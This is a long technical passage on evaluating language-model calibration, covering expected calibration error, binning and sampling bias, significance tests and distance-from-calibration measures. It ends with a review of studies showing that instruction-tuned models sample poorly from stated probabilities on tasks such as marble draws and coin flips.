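With prediction intervals, every prediction counts at every level, because the evaluator can check the same prediction's 50%, 75% and 95% intervals. All levels therefore have the same number of cases, and the evaluator chooses which levels to test, so an unweighted area is a natural summary. But the deviations at different levels are not independent. If the intervals are nested, a true value outside the 95% interval is also outside the 75% and 50% intervals, so one bad prediction affects the curve at several levels.

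Equal weighting also counts levels that few people use, such as 20% intervals. In the example, coverages below 50% contribute 0.025 of the 0.09. Pernot (2022), in *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry*, considers low coverages of little practical interest and checks intervals only at 50%, 75% and 95%. To calculate the area, Pernot instead uses one-sided ranges, counting how often the true value falls below the value the model gives for each probability. These ranges can reveal that a model's predictions are systematically too high or too low. To judge whether an area is larger than chance would explain, Pernot compares it with half the area of the 95% confidence band around the curve.

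Pernot also reports a calibration error, the square root of the sum of the squared deviations. Because it sums the squared deviations instead of averaging them, it grows with the number of levels. A constant deviation of 0.10 gives 0.32 with ten levels and 1.0 with 100, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same number of levels.

A small area can also hide large errors in part of the data. In one of Pernot's artificial examples, the calibration error was 0.048 for the full set of predictions but 1.3 for those with positive predicted values. The ranges for that half were too wide and off-centre, but errors in the other half offset these errors in the full set.

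In another example, Pernot (2023, *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*) took 5,000 artificial predictions with correct error bars and shuffled the error bars at random among the predictions. Comparing the overall spread of the errors with the average error bar did not reveal the problem, because the ratio was still 0.98, where 1 is ideal. But when Pernot divided each error by its own error bar, the variance was 53.8 instead of 1, because some large errors now had tiny error bars.

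### Rescaling against a baseline

A low deviation may only mean that the task is easy. On the bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, a program that ignores the contents and gives each colour 0.5 has a TV of only 0.0025 from the ideal. One way to allow for this is to compare the model with such a uniform guesser:

rescaled score = 1 − (model's deviation / guesser's deviation).

A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than the guesser scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The next table shows the score of a model with a TV of 0.05 on each of three bags from earlier sections.

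| Contents of the bag | Guesser's TV | Model's TV | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 1, 1 and 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 51 and 98 | 0.158 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| 98 and 99 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | −18.7 |

The first two scores are useful for comparing tasks because they show how much of the guesser's error the model avoids. The third is very low only because the guesser is almost perfect on that bag. The model's absolute error is the same on all three bags, so it puts the same amount at risk for a user who bets on the colours.

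Averaging rescaled scores therefore gives nearly even tasks far too much influence. The average for these three bags is −5.7. Averaging the deviations first and then rescaling is safer, and gives 1 − 0.05/0.203 = 0.75. The evaluator should report the original deviations too, because the rescaled score is not in units of probability.

The uniform guesser cannot serve as a baseline for the ECE. On questions with four options, it has 25% confidence in each answer and is right 25% of the time. Its ECE is therefore zero, and the formula would divide by zero.

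A possible alternative baseline is a version of the same model that assigns 100% confidence to every answer. Its ECE is its error rate, which is 0.30 for A and 0.22 for B, so the rescaled scores are 0.43 for A and 0.59 for B. This baseline is harder to beat for accurate models. Two models with an ECE of 0.05 are equally far from calibration, but one that is right 95% of the time gets a rescaled score of zero, while one that is right half the time gets 0.90. The first model gets zero because its ECE would be the same if it assigned 100% confidence to every answer.

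An evaluator can test whether a model's confidence levels are useful at all by rescaling the Brier score, which is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lane explains that this score has a part for calibration, which here is the square of the root mean square deviation, and a part that improves the score when the model separates its better answers from its worse ones. The natural baseline for the rescaling is to give every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy.

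| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.237 | 0.152 |
| Baseline's Brier score | 0.210 | 0.172 |
| Rescaled score | −0.13 | 0.12 |

By this measure, A's confidence levels are worse than assuming a 70% chance for every answer, which would give smaller squared errors. B's are somewhat better than assuming 78% each time. The ECE can't show this difference because both baselines have an ECE of zero. But the Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone, so it should accompany the ECE rather than replace it.

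### What to report beside the score

The most useful addition to a single score is the deviation curve with the number of answers at each confidence level. Readers can use these to calculate every summary of A and B in this section and to apply weights that suit their own use. The counts also show whether a large deviation comes from 600 answers or from two.

The report should give the direction of the error at each level, for example by listing accuracy next to confidence. If there is room for only one more number, the signed mean is a good choice, because comparing it with the ECE shows whether nearly all the errors are in the same direction.

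Evaluators should also write out the formula, because abbreviations are ambiguous. In Lane's review, MCE stands for both maximum and marginal calibration error, and ACE for both adaptive and average calibration error. Evaluators should choose the weights before seeing the results, since anyone who chooses afterwards between the ECE and the unweighted mean can make either A or B rank first.

Studying every curve is impractical when there are dozens of models or subjects to compare. For large collections of data, Tygert suggests calculating one score for each case and inspecting the plots of those with high scores. If the score is an average, this would miss the model that got half of the answers it gave with 99% confidence wrong. Also screening on the maximum deviation, among levels with a minimum number of answers, would catch it.

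## How much of a score comes from sampling and grouping?

A model's measured accuracy at a given confidence level may be higher or lower than its true accuracy by chance. If the model is perfectly calibrated, a difference in either direction raises its score, so it will score above zero on almost any finite test.

### The deviation that chance produces

Suppose a model is right half the time, on average, when it gives 50% confidence. In a test with ten such answers, it gets exactly five right only 25% of the time. It gets four or six right 41% of the time, for a deviation of 0.10 between accuracy and confidence, and in the remaining 34% of tests the deviation is at least 0.20. The average deviation is 0.12 with ten answers and 0.04 with 100.

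A short formula gives these averages approximately. If n independent answers are each right with probability c, the share of right answers has a variance of c(1 − c)/n. Its error roughly follows a normal distribution, whose average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. So

expected deviation ≈ 0.80 × √( c(1 − c) / n ).

The same reasoning works for a whole answer distribution. Each answer x with probability p(x) has its own chance error, and total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute errors:

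expected TV ≈ 0.40 × Σ √( p(x)(1 − p(x)) / n ).

For k equally likely answers, this simplifies to 0.40 × √((k − 1)/n). The table shows the average deviation of a model that matches the ideal exactly.

| Ideal | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% right | 0.123 | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| 70% right | 0.112 | 0.037 | 0.012 |
| 95% right | 0.060 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| Four equally likely answers | 0.225 | 0.069 | 0.022 |

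Halving the chance deviation takes four times as many samples. The deviation is much larger when there are many possible answers. If a model picks a whole number from 1 to 100 uniformly at random, and the evaluator asks it 100 times, the average total variation distance (TV) from the ideal is 0.37.

Chance adds much less to a large deviation than to a small one. If a model states 70% confidence and is right half the time, its true deviation is 0.20, and the average measured deviation with ten answers is 0.21. Chance errors rarely reverse the sign of such a large gap, so they mostly cancel in the average. In a study of how models pick numbers, described in the next section, the total variation distance estimated from samples was 0.728 and the exact value was 0.708. Small tests therefore understate the difference between well-calibrated and badly calibrated models, because they make the former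 look worse but barely change the scores of the latter.

### Questions per level and draws per question

A test has two sample sizes: the number of questions at each confidence level and the number of times the evaluator asks each question. Asking a question more times gives a better estimate of the model's answer distribution for that question. If the evaluator can read the token probabilities of a one-token answer, sampling is unnecessary. But repeating questions is a poor substitute for adding new ones when the aim is to estimate accuracy.

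Suppose a model has 70% confidence on each of 100 questions, and the evaluator asks each question ten times. If the model gives the same answer every time, the ten replies to a question are all right or all wrong. Treating the 1,000 replies as independent gives a standard error of 0.014 for the accuracy. The correct standard error for estimating accuracy on new questions of the same kind is 0.046, the same as with one reply per question.

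Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, separates two aims that call for different error margins. One is to describe a model's performance on a fixed set of problems, and the other is to predict its performance on the wider population that the problems represent. For m questions asked n times each, the variance of the measured accuracy is

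- W/(mn) for the fixed questions;
- B/m + W/(mn) for the wider population.

B is the variance between questions in the chance of success, and W is the average variance between replies to the same question. In the example, B is 0.21 and W is zero, so the accuracy on those 100 questions has no sampling error. Ye cites research on computer code in which the usual interval, which pools all replies, was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide for new ones.

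When confidence is measured by agreement among samples, drawing too few samples per question can also make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model gives its most probable answer 70% of the time on every question, and that answer is right on 70% of the questions, so the model is perfectly calibrated. With ten samples per question, the measured share of that answer varies, mostly between 0.5 and 0.9, but accuracy is 70% at every measured share. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then about 0.11, even with a million questions and the most probable answer correctly identified for each, and only more samples per question reduce it.

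### Wide bins and narrow bins

Token probabilities often give every answer its own confidence level. The accuracy at each level is then either 0 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated model has large deviations. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes an ECE computed this way as typically meaningless. Grouping the answers into bins makes the accuracies usable but introduces its own errors.

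Wide bins let opposite errors cancel. Suppose a bin covers confidences from 0.80 to 0.90. Half of its answers have a confidence of 0.82 and are right 92% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and are right 78% of the time. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although the deviation is 0.10 at both levels. Splitting the bin at 0.85 would reveal the error. With unlimited data, binning can therefore make the ECE too low but never too high.

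Narrow bins contain fewer answers, which increases the deviation due to chance. The next table applies the formula to a perfectly calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Number of bins | Answers per bin | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.33 |

Collecting more answers doesn't help if the evaluator uses them to make the bins narrower. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that if the number of answers per bin stays bounded, the score of a perfectly calibrated model never falls below a "noise floor". With ten answers in every bin, their formula gives an average squared deviation of 1/60, whose square root is 0.13. For the same model, cumulative measures shrink to zero as the test grows.

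### Measuring and reducing the bias

The two effects of binning work in opposite directions, so it isn't obvious whether a published ECE is too high or too low. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, answered this for simulated models whose true error they knew. They took the outputs of ten image classifiers and fitted one smooth curve to the distribution of confidences and another to the accuracy at each confidence. They calculated the true error from these curves, drew 1,000 artificial test sets and compared the average measured error with the true one. They defined error as a root mean square, which gives more weight to large deviations.

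The standard method, with 15 bins of equal width, could give too high or too low a score, depending on the number of bins and the size of the test. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of answers consistently gave less biased scores than bins of equal width. Many of the classifiers gave most of their answers at very high confidence, so equal-width bins put most answers in the top bin and very few in the others. Bins with equal numbers of answers should also suit language models, whose stated confidences often cluster at a few high values.

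The best number of bins grew with the size of the test, so no fixed number was best. Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing it with a "monotonic sweep". The evaluator starts with two bins containing equal numbers of answers and adds one bin at a time until a bin has lower accuracy than the one just below it in confidence, then goes back to the previous number of bins. They reason that a sensible model should not become less accurate as its confidence rises, so a fall in accuracy probably comes from noise.

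An older correction estimates the chance contribution and subtracts it. For n answers at one level, with a share a correct, the corrected squared deviation is

(a − c)² − a(1 − a)/(n − 1).

If six out of ten answers at 50% confidence are right, subtracting the estimated sampling variance from the squared deviation gives 0.010 − 0.027 = −0.017. A true squared deviation can't be negative, but over many tests the corrected values average to the true one. The evaluator should therefore add up the corrected values for all levels before taking a square root.

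With equal numbers of answers per bin, the sweep had about 30% less average absolute bias than the older correction, though the older correction did better on perfectly calibrated models. Roelofs and colleagues also used the scores to choose among three methods of adjusting a model's confidences. They chose the best method for seven of the ten classifiers when they used the sweep, but for only three when they used the standard ECE.

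The sweep is riskier for language models, because some of them have almost the same accuracy at every confidence they state. Suppose a model's stated confidences are spread evenly from 50% to 90%, but it is right 70% of the time at every level. Its true ECE is 0.10. With two bins, measured accuracy is about as likely to fall as to rise from the lower bin to the higher one, so about half the time the sweep would go back to a single bin and report an error near zero. The older correction is safer unless the reliability diagram clearly rises.

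### A test against a simulated calibrated model

Since a score above zero is not evidence of miscalibration, an evaluator needs to know what a calibrated model would have scored on the same test. A simulation can show this:

1. Calculate the score from the real results.
2. Keep every answer's confidence, but replace its result with a random one that is right with a probability equal to that confidence.
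3. Calculate the score again, using the same rule for making bins.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 10,000 times.
5. Find the share of simulated scores that are at least as high as the real one. If it is below 5%, reject the hypothesis that the model is calibrated.

A 200-question test with the confidence levels of models A and B has 20 answers at 60%, 60 at 80% and 120 at 95%. On this test, the formula gives a calibrated model an average ECE of 0.031, with a standard deviation of about 0.014. B's ECE of 0.09 is more than four standard deviations above that average, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. An ECE of 0.04 would be consistent with perfect calibration.

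For a known-chance task, the evaluator instead draws as many answers from the ideal distribution as the model gave and calculates their TV distance from that distribution. The procedure is otherwise the same.

Testing each level separately makes a false alarm more likely. With ten levels and a 5% false alarm rate at each, a perfectly calibrated model has a 40% chance of failing at least one test. To avoid this, the evaluator can divide each level's deviation by its standard error, record the largest value in each simulation, and compare the model's largest value with those. The simulation also assumes that results are independent. A model that misreads a passage may get all ten questions about it wrong, and shared errors like these will cause too many false alarms.

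Passing the test is weak evidence of calibration unless the test uses many answers. In simulations with evenly spread confidences, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 answers to detect a calibration error of 2 percentage points. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 points. Many benchmarks are too small to distinguish a well-calibrated model from a moderately miscalibrated one.

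### A bootstrap interval

An evaluator can use the bootstrap to estimate how precise a score is, which the simulation test doesn't show. The bootstrap treats the questions in the test set as a stand-in for the population of questions. From a set of 200 questions, the evaluator draws 200 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the replies to each question drawn. The evaluator then makes the bins again, recalculates the score and repeats the process several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of these scores is the 95% interval.

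This interval cannot show whether a model is calibrated, because an ECE is never negative and almost every resampled score is above zero. The interval is also too high, because resampling adds a second round of chance error to the first. Subtracting the average resampled score's excess over the original score removes only part of the score's bias, about 40% for a perfectly calibrated model at a single confidence level.

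The bootstrap is more useful for comparing two models on the same questions. The evaluator draws one set of questions, calculates both models' scores and records the difference. If the models have similar confidences and similar errors, the biases in their scores largely cancel in the difference. If one model is much better calibrated, its score has the larger upward bias, so the true difference is probably greater than the measured difference.

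Bootstrap intervals can also be unreliable when there are few draws per question. Ye tested a common version of the bootstrap that treats the share of correct draws for each question as the true chance of success. The intervals were for quantities such as the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least half the time. In 41 of 135 simulated settings, they contained the true value less often than they should have.

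### Why the exact ECE can jump

Even with unlimited data, a small change in a model's confidences can cause a large change in its ECE. Suppose a model gives half its answers at 49% confidence and is never right on them, and gives the other half at 51% and is always right. The deviation is 0.49 at both levels, so the ECE is 0.49. If every confidence moves by one percentage point to 50%, the model is right on half of the answers at that level, so it is perfectly calibrated and the ECE is zero.

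The ECE is discontinuous. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, give a similar example and show that binning doesn't fix this. An even number of equal-width bins puts a boundary at 50%, which separates the two groups and gives an ECE of 0.49. With an odd number, such as 15, both groups fall in the middle bin and the ECE is zero. Błasiok and colleagues also cite two studies of real models in which changing the number of bins could change which of two models looked better calibrated.

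### The distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring instead how far the confidences would have to move. If f(x) is the model's confidence on question x, the distance from calibration is

minimum of the average of |f(x) − g(x)|,

where g can be any perfectly calibrated set of confidences for the same questions. In the example, the distance is at most 0.01. A small change to the confidences can only change this distance by a small amount.

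The distance is at most the ECE. Replacing each confidence with the accuracy at its level calibrates the model, and the average change is the ECE. The distance is at least the size of the signed mean (overall accuracy minus average confidence). Calibrated confidences average to the overall accuracy, so the confidences must move by at least that much on average.

For models A and B, the ECE equals the size of the signed mean, so these limits fix their distances at 0.17 and 0.09. Model M from the previous section has errors in both directions, so its distance can be smaller than its ECE of 0.14. We can calibrate M by moving the answers at 60% confidence up to 80%, and the answers at 80% and 95% to 83%, which is their combined accuracy. This changes confidence by an average of 0.10, so M's distance is at most 0.10.

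*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing the calibration distance exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. The paper also gives a method for approximating the distance. Estimating it from samples is difficult too, because the number of samples required grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible questions.

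### Confidences and outcomes alone

Most tests record only a confidence and a result for each answer, which is not enough to determine the distance from calibration. The next table, adapted from a proof by Błasiok and colleagues, shows why, using four kinds of question and two possible cases. The repair in each case is a new set of confidences that is perfectly calibrated.

| Kind of question | Share | Confidence | Case 1: chance of being right | Case 1: repair | Case 2: chance of being right | Case 2: repair |
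|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 50% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | 10% | 40% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Average change | | | | 0.04 | | 0.10 |

In both cases, the model is right on 40% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence and on 60% of the answers it gives with 40% confidence. An evaluator who sees only confidences and outcomes cannot tell the cases apart. In case 1, a few questions cause the miscalibration, and changing the confidence on those is enough to fix it. In case 2, every question at the same confidence level has the same chance of being answered correctly, so the best fix changes the confidence on all of them.

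The lower distance from calibration is the smallest distance consistent with the observed confidences and outcomes. In calculating it, the evaluator may assign different new confidences to answers at the same level, as if the questions contained the information needed to do so. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) proves that it equals a Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn the observed distribution of confidence-outcome pairs into a perfectly calibrated one, if changing an outcome from wrong to right counts as much as moving a confidence from 0 to 1.

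The upper distance is the largest distance consistent with the same data. It allows only repairs that give all answers at one level the same new confidence. The true distance lies between the two, and Błasiok and colleagues prove that

upper distance ≤ 4 × √(lower distance).

If the lower distance is 0.0001, the true distance could therefore be as high as 0.04. The square root is unavoidable because no measure based only on confidences and outcomes can approximate the true distance with better than quadratic accuracy. For example, if the confidences in the table were 49% and 51% instead of 40% and 60%, with the other numbers adjusted to match, the two average changes would be 0.0004 and 0.01.

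### Smooth, interval and kernel calibration

Błasiok and colleagues identify three measures that an evaluator can calculate from confidences and outcomes and that stay within known limits of the true distance. The smooth calibration error is

maximum of the average of w(c) × (y − c),

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weight w(c) must lie between −1 and 1, and the weights of two confidence levels may differ by no more than the levels themselves. Without this last condition, the best choice would be +1 wherever the model is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident, which gives the ECE. In the 49% and 51% example, the condition allows the two weights to differ by only 0.02, so the smooth error is ½ × 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0049. The smooth error is always between half the lower distance and twice the lower distance.

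Interval calibration adds a penalty for wide bins. For each way of dividing the confidences into bins, the evaluator adds the average bin width to the binned ECE, then takes the smallest total, which is never below the true distance from calibration. Adding the average bin width to an ordinary binned ECE also gives an upper limit on that distance, apart from sampling error. With ten bins of width 0.1, an ECE of 0.03 shows only that the distance is at most 0.13. Błasiok and colleagues recommend adding the width whenever evaluators use bins, and shifting all the boundaries by a random amount.

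Kernel calibration compares the errors of every pair of answers:

√( (1/n²) Σ (yᵢ − cᵢ)(yⱼ − cⱼ) K(cᵢ, cⱼ) ).

The kernel K gives more weight to pairs with similar confidences. Errors in the same direction at nearby levels increase the score, and opposite errors reduce it. With the Laplace kernel, e raised to the power −|cᵢ − cⱼ|, the score stays within known limits of the distance from calibration. The more common Gaussian kernel can give a badly calibrated model a score that is far too small.

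Here are the results for the model with 49% and 51% confidence, assuming unlimited data.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact ECE | 0.49 |
| ECE with 10 equal-width bins | 0.49 |
| ECE with 15 equal-width bins | 0 |
| Distance from calibration | at most 0.01 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.0049 |
| Interval calibration error | 0.02 |
| Laplace kernel calibration error | 0.049 |

These scores are on different scales, so an evaluator should not compare one model's smooth error with another's kernel error.

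The smooth error is the most practical of the three for large tests. Finding the best weights means solving a linear program with a condition for every pair of answers. Hu and colleagues sort the answers by confidence, so that only the conditions between neighbouring answers are needed, and solve the problem one answer at a time. The running time for n answers grows as n log²(n), only slightly faster than n itself. On 32,768 answers, their program took about 2 seconds, compared with 245 seconds for a general-purpose solver.

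Hu and colleagues also define a formal calibration test. It must accept a perfectly calibrated model and reject one whose lower distance is at least ε, each with a probability of at least two thirds. A test using the smooth error needs a number of answers that grows as 1/ε², so detecting an error one tenth the size takes 100 times as many answers. They prove that a test using a practical version of interval calibration needs at least on the order of 1/ε^2.5 answers. At that rate, detecting an error one tenth the size would take about 316 times as many.

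Small samples still inflate the smooth error. Hu and colleagues tested an artificial model with a true lower distance of 0.01. The smallest threshold at which most runs of the test accepted the model was 0.07 with 65 answers, and it fell to 0.01 only with 1,025. Evaluators should therefore use the simulation test with this measure too.

### The distance and the deviation curve

The distance from calibration measures how much the confidences would have to change to become calibrated, which the deviation curve does not show. Correcting A's deviation of 0.20 at 95% confidence requires a large change, while correcting the two deviations of 0.49 in the last example requires a change of only 0.01. The curve, unlike the distance, also depends on how the evaluator groups the answers.

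The curve shows where the errors are and, if they are signed, their direction. The direction can matter more than how far the confidences must move to calibrate the model. Gopalan and colleagues compare two models like the one above. The good model is never right at 49% confidence and always right at 51%, and the bad model is the reverse. Changing every confidence to 50% would calibrate either model, so each is at most 0.01 from calibration. But a user who accepts only answers above 50% confidence would always be right with the good model and always wrong with the bad one. The signed error at 51% is +0.49 for the good model and −0.51 for the bad one.

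A small distance therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions when the user has a sharp threshold. Gopalan and colleagues prove that adding random noise to each confidence before deciding limits how bad these decisions can be. With noise much larger than one percentage point, about half of the answers the user accepts from the bad model would be right, but the good model's accepted answers would also drop to about half right.

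For most reports, the deviation curve is more useful than the distance because users can look up the deviation at the confidence levels they rely on. The smooth error is worth adding when confidences take many values and the errors change direction between nearby levels. If the ECE and the absolute value of the signed mean are almost equal after correcting for chance, the distance must lie between them, so there is no need to calculate it separately.

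## How close do language models come when the right probabilities are known?

In some tests where the right probabilities are known, researchers ask the model for a random draw, such as the colour of a marble or the result of a coin flip, and compare its distribution of answers with the stated chances. In others, they ask it to report the chances. Instruction-tuned models usually put far too much probability on one answer when asked for a draw, even if they can report the chances accurately.

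### Marble draws and word problems

Lovering and colleagues built their 2024 marble test from five sentence templates, 300 pairs of numbers and 110 ordered pairs of colours, which makes 165,000 problems. They ran it on eight open-weight models and four OpenAI models. Their prompts explicitly told the instruction-tuned models to give each token a probability that matched the numbers in the text.

Their published examples show that the score they call a Wasserstein distance is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two lists of probabilities. With two colours and a valid mass of 1, both probabilities are off by the same amount, d, so the total variation distance (TV) is d and the straight-line distance is √(d² + d²), or √2 × d. The next table checks this against their scores for a bag with 51 marbles of one colour and 98 of another.

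| Behaviour | TV | √2 × TV | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the rarer colour | 0.658 | 0.930 | 0.93 |
| Always the more common colour | 0.342 | 0.484 | 0.48 |
| 90% on the more common colour | 0.242 | 0.343 | 0.34 |
| 70% on the more common colour | 0.042 | 0.060 | 0.06 |

Dividing a score by √2 therefore gives the TV, and this also works for averages as long as the valid mass is close to 1. On the marble problems, the valid mass was at least 0.99 for eight of the 12 instruction-tuned models. The TV values in the next table are calculated this way and do not appear in the study.

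| Model or rule | Published score | TV |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on the larger count | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 50% on each colour | – | 0.17 |
| gpt-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| gpt-4o | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| gpt-4-turbo | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Always the larger count | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Always the first colour | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The equal-split row is also calculated. Always choosing the larger count has a TV of 1 minus that colour's share of the bag, so the larger count must average about 67% of the marbles. An equal split is then off by about 17 percentage points on average. All 12 models scored worse than an equal split, even though it doesn't use the counts. Six of them, including gpt-4o, did significantly better than always choosing the larger count.

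The models sometimes came close to the right proportions. For a bag with 51 purple and 98 white marbles, gpt-4o gave purple a probability of 0.245, while the correct value was 0.342, a total variation distance of 0.10. But for the nearly even bag from earlier sections, it gave red a probability of 0.997.

The word problems use the same numbers in other settings, such as lightning striking one tree in a grove of spruces and cedars. On them gpt-4o scored 0.57, and no model beat the 0.44 scored by always choosing the larger count. These scores do not convert to TV because the OpenAI models often answered with a word that was not an option, and their valid mass was as low as 0.46. A low valid mass raises the score even if the proportions are perfect. On the bag of 51 and 98, a model with the right proportions but a valid mass of 0.5 would score 0.37.

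In the third test, the models had to pick a whole number uniformly from a short range. The ideal probability of each number averaged 23%. The base models came close, giving their most likely number 28%, but the instruction-tuned models gave theirs 66%.

### The effect of order and wording

The order of the options can affect the answer as well as their stated chances. When the prompt listed purple before white, gpt-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple for all 100 pairs of numbers that Lovering and colleagues tried. When white came first, it tended to choose whichever colour had more marbles. Given 51 purple and then 98 white marbles, it gave purple a probability of 0.998, for a TV of 0.66. Llama-3.1-8B tended to choose whichever colour came second.

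A single problem cannot reveal a bias like this, because a model that chooses the first colour and one that chooses the larger count give the same answer whenever the larger count comes first. Lovering and colleagues separated the two by testing every pair of colours in both orders, with the larger number first in half of the problems. They also had gpt-4o write 500 new introductions and 500 new templates, and retested three open models on them. The scores changed little, apart from a moderate rise for Yi-1.5-9B on the new templates.

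How often the numbers in a problem appear in text may also affect calibration. Lovering and colleagues looked up the frequency of each number in Dolma, a public collection of three trillion tokens of text. For base models on the marble problems, calibration was worse when one number was much more common than the other, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.71. For the OpenAI models, calibration was better when the difference in frequency was larger. One possible reason is that small numbers are more common in text, so a large difference in frequency often means a lopsided bag, and a model that always chooses the larger count does better on lopsided bags.

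People are not good at random choices either. Lovering and colleagues had ten volunteers and three OpenAI models play heads or tails against a program that tried to predict each choice from the previous ones. A random player would win half the rounds. The volunteers won 33%, gpt-4o 36% and gpt-3.5 40%. These results do not show how far a player's share of heads was from 50%, because a player can choose heads half the time and still be predictable.

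### Coin flips, dice and stated rates

In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat on ten short prompts, including a coin flip, a die roll and a draw from a deck of cards. They collected five replies to a plain version of each prompt and five to a version that added a phrase such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". Every reply was a possible outcome, but the models' probabilities were far from the theoretical ones.

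GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat always answered "heads". When the prompt called the coin fair, they gave heads average probabilities of 0.999 and 0.998. That works out to a TV of about 0.50 for each model, the largest possible for a fair coin. For a fair die, GPT-4.1 gave the number 4 a probability of 0.92 instead of 0.17, so its TV was at least 0.76.

Asking explicitly for randomness did not reliably help. It lowered GPT-4.1's probability for its chosen playing card from 0.4 to 0.13, but raised DeepSeek-Chat's from 0.6 to 0.994. The ideal probability is 0.02.

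Toney-Wails and Wails compared the probability of the model's reply, and the entropy of its token probabilities, with the theoretical values. They did not calculate TV. The probability of one reply determines the whole distribution for a coin, but for a deck of cards it leaves the other 51 probabilities untested. Some of the plain prompts also have no clear ideal distribution. A model that always picks *Hamlet* when asked for a Shakespeare play has followed the instruction, because the request does not imply that every play should be equally likely.

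Telling a model how often to give each answer removes that ambiguity. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave gpt-4o such instructions and counted its answers over 200 separate calls at temperature 1.

| Stated rates (%) | gpt-4o's answers (%) | TV |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 30 | 100, 0 | 0.30 |
| 50, 30, 20 | 98, 2, 1 | 0.48 |
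| 50, 0, 0, 0, 50 | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.60 |

Chance explains little of this. Even for five equally likely answers, a perfect sampler would have an average TV of only about 0.06 with 200 calls. The stated rates determined which answer gpt-4o gave, but did not make its answers vary. Swapping the rates for A and B moved its answers from A to B, and it never gave an option with a stated rate of zero.

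Raising the temperature is too weak a remedy. Jang and colleagues found that on some tasks the top answer's logit, the raw score that software converts into a probability, was 14 higher than the next answer's. That makes the top answer e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, times as likely. The temperature divides this gap, so reaching odds of 70 to 30 would take a temperature of about 17, while OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

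When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, gpt-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. Jang and colleagues also found favourite numbers in five other families of instruction-tuned models, and they report the same failure in frontier-scale models. However, their most detailed results are for gpt-4o, a 2024 model, and for small open models.

These studies are easiest to compare on the fair coin task. They use the same ideal distribution and the same distance measure, and at temperature 1, counting answers estimates the same distribution as reading token probabilities. However, the prompts were worded differently.

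| Model | Method | TV from a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 200 answers | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 200 answers | 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, base | 200 answers | 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, instruction-tuned | 200 answers | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 200 answers | 0.50 |
| gpt-4o | 200 answers | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | Token probabilities | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Token probabilities | 0.50 |

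With 200 answers, a perfect sampler would average about 0.03, so the base version of Llama is close to ideal. GPT-4.1 is further from ideal than gpt-4o, but a different prompt could explain the difference.

### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning makes models more likely to give a valid answer, but it also makes their answers less varied. In the marble problems of Lovering and colleagues, it raised the total probability that each of the eight open models gave to valid answers, and it lowered the entropy of their distributions by an average of 0.50 bits. The tuned models had less than half the entropy of the ideal distribution.

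Jang and colleagues measured the effect in TV on five tasks: a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, a uniform choice from 1 to 5 and two uneven choices among five options. From the base to the tuned version, the average TV rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. There were exceptions, such as the 70/30 choice, where Llama's TV fell from 0.15 to 0.02. The base models also sampled poorly on both uneven five-way choices, with TVs of 0.30 or more.

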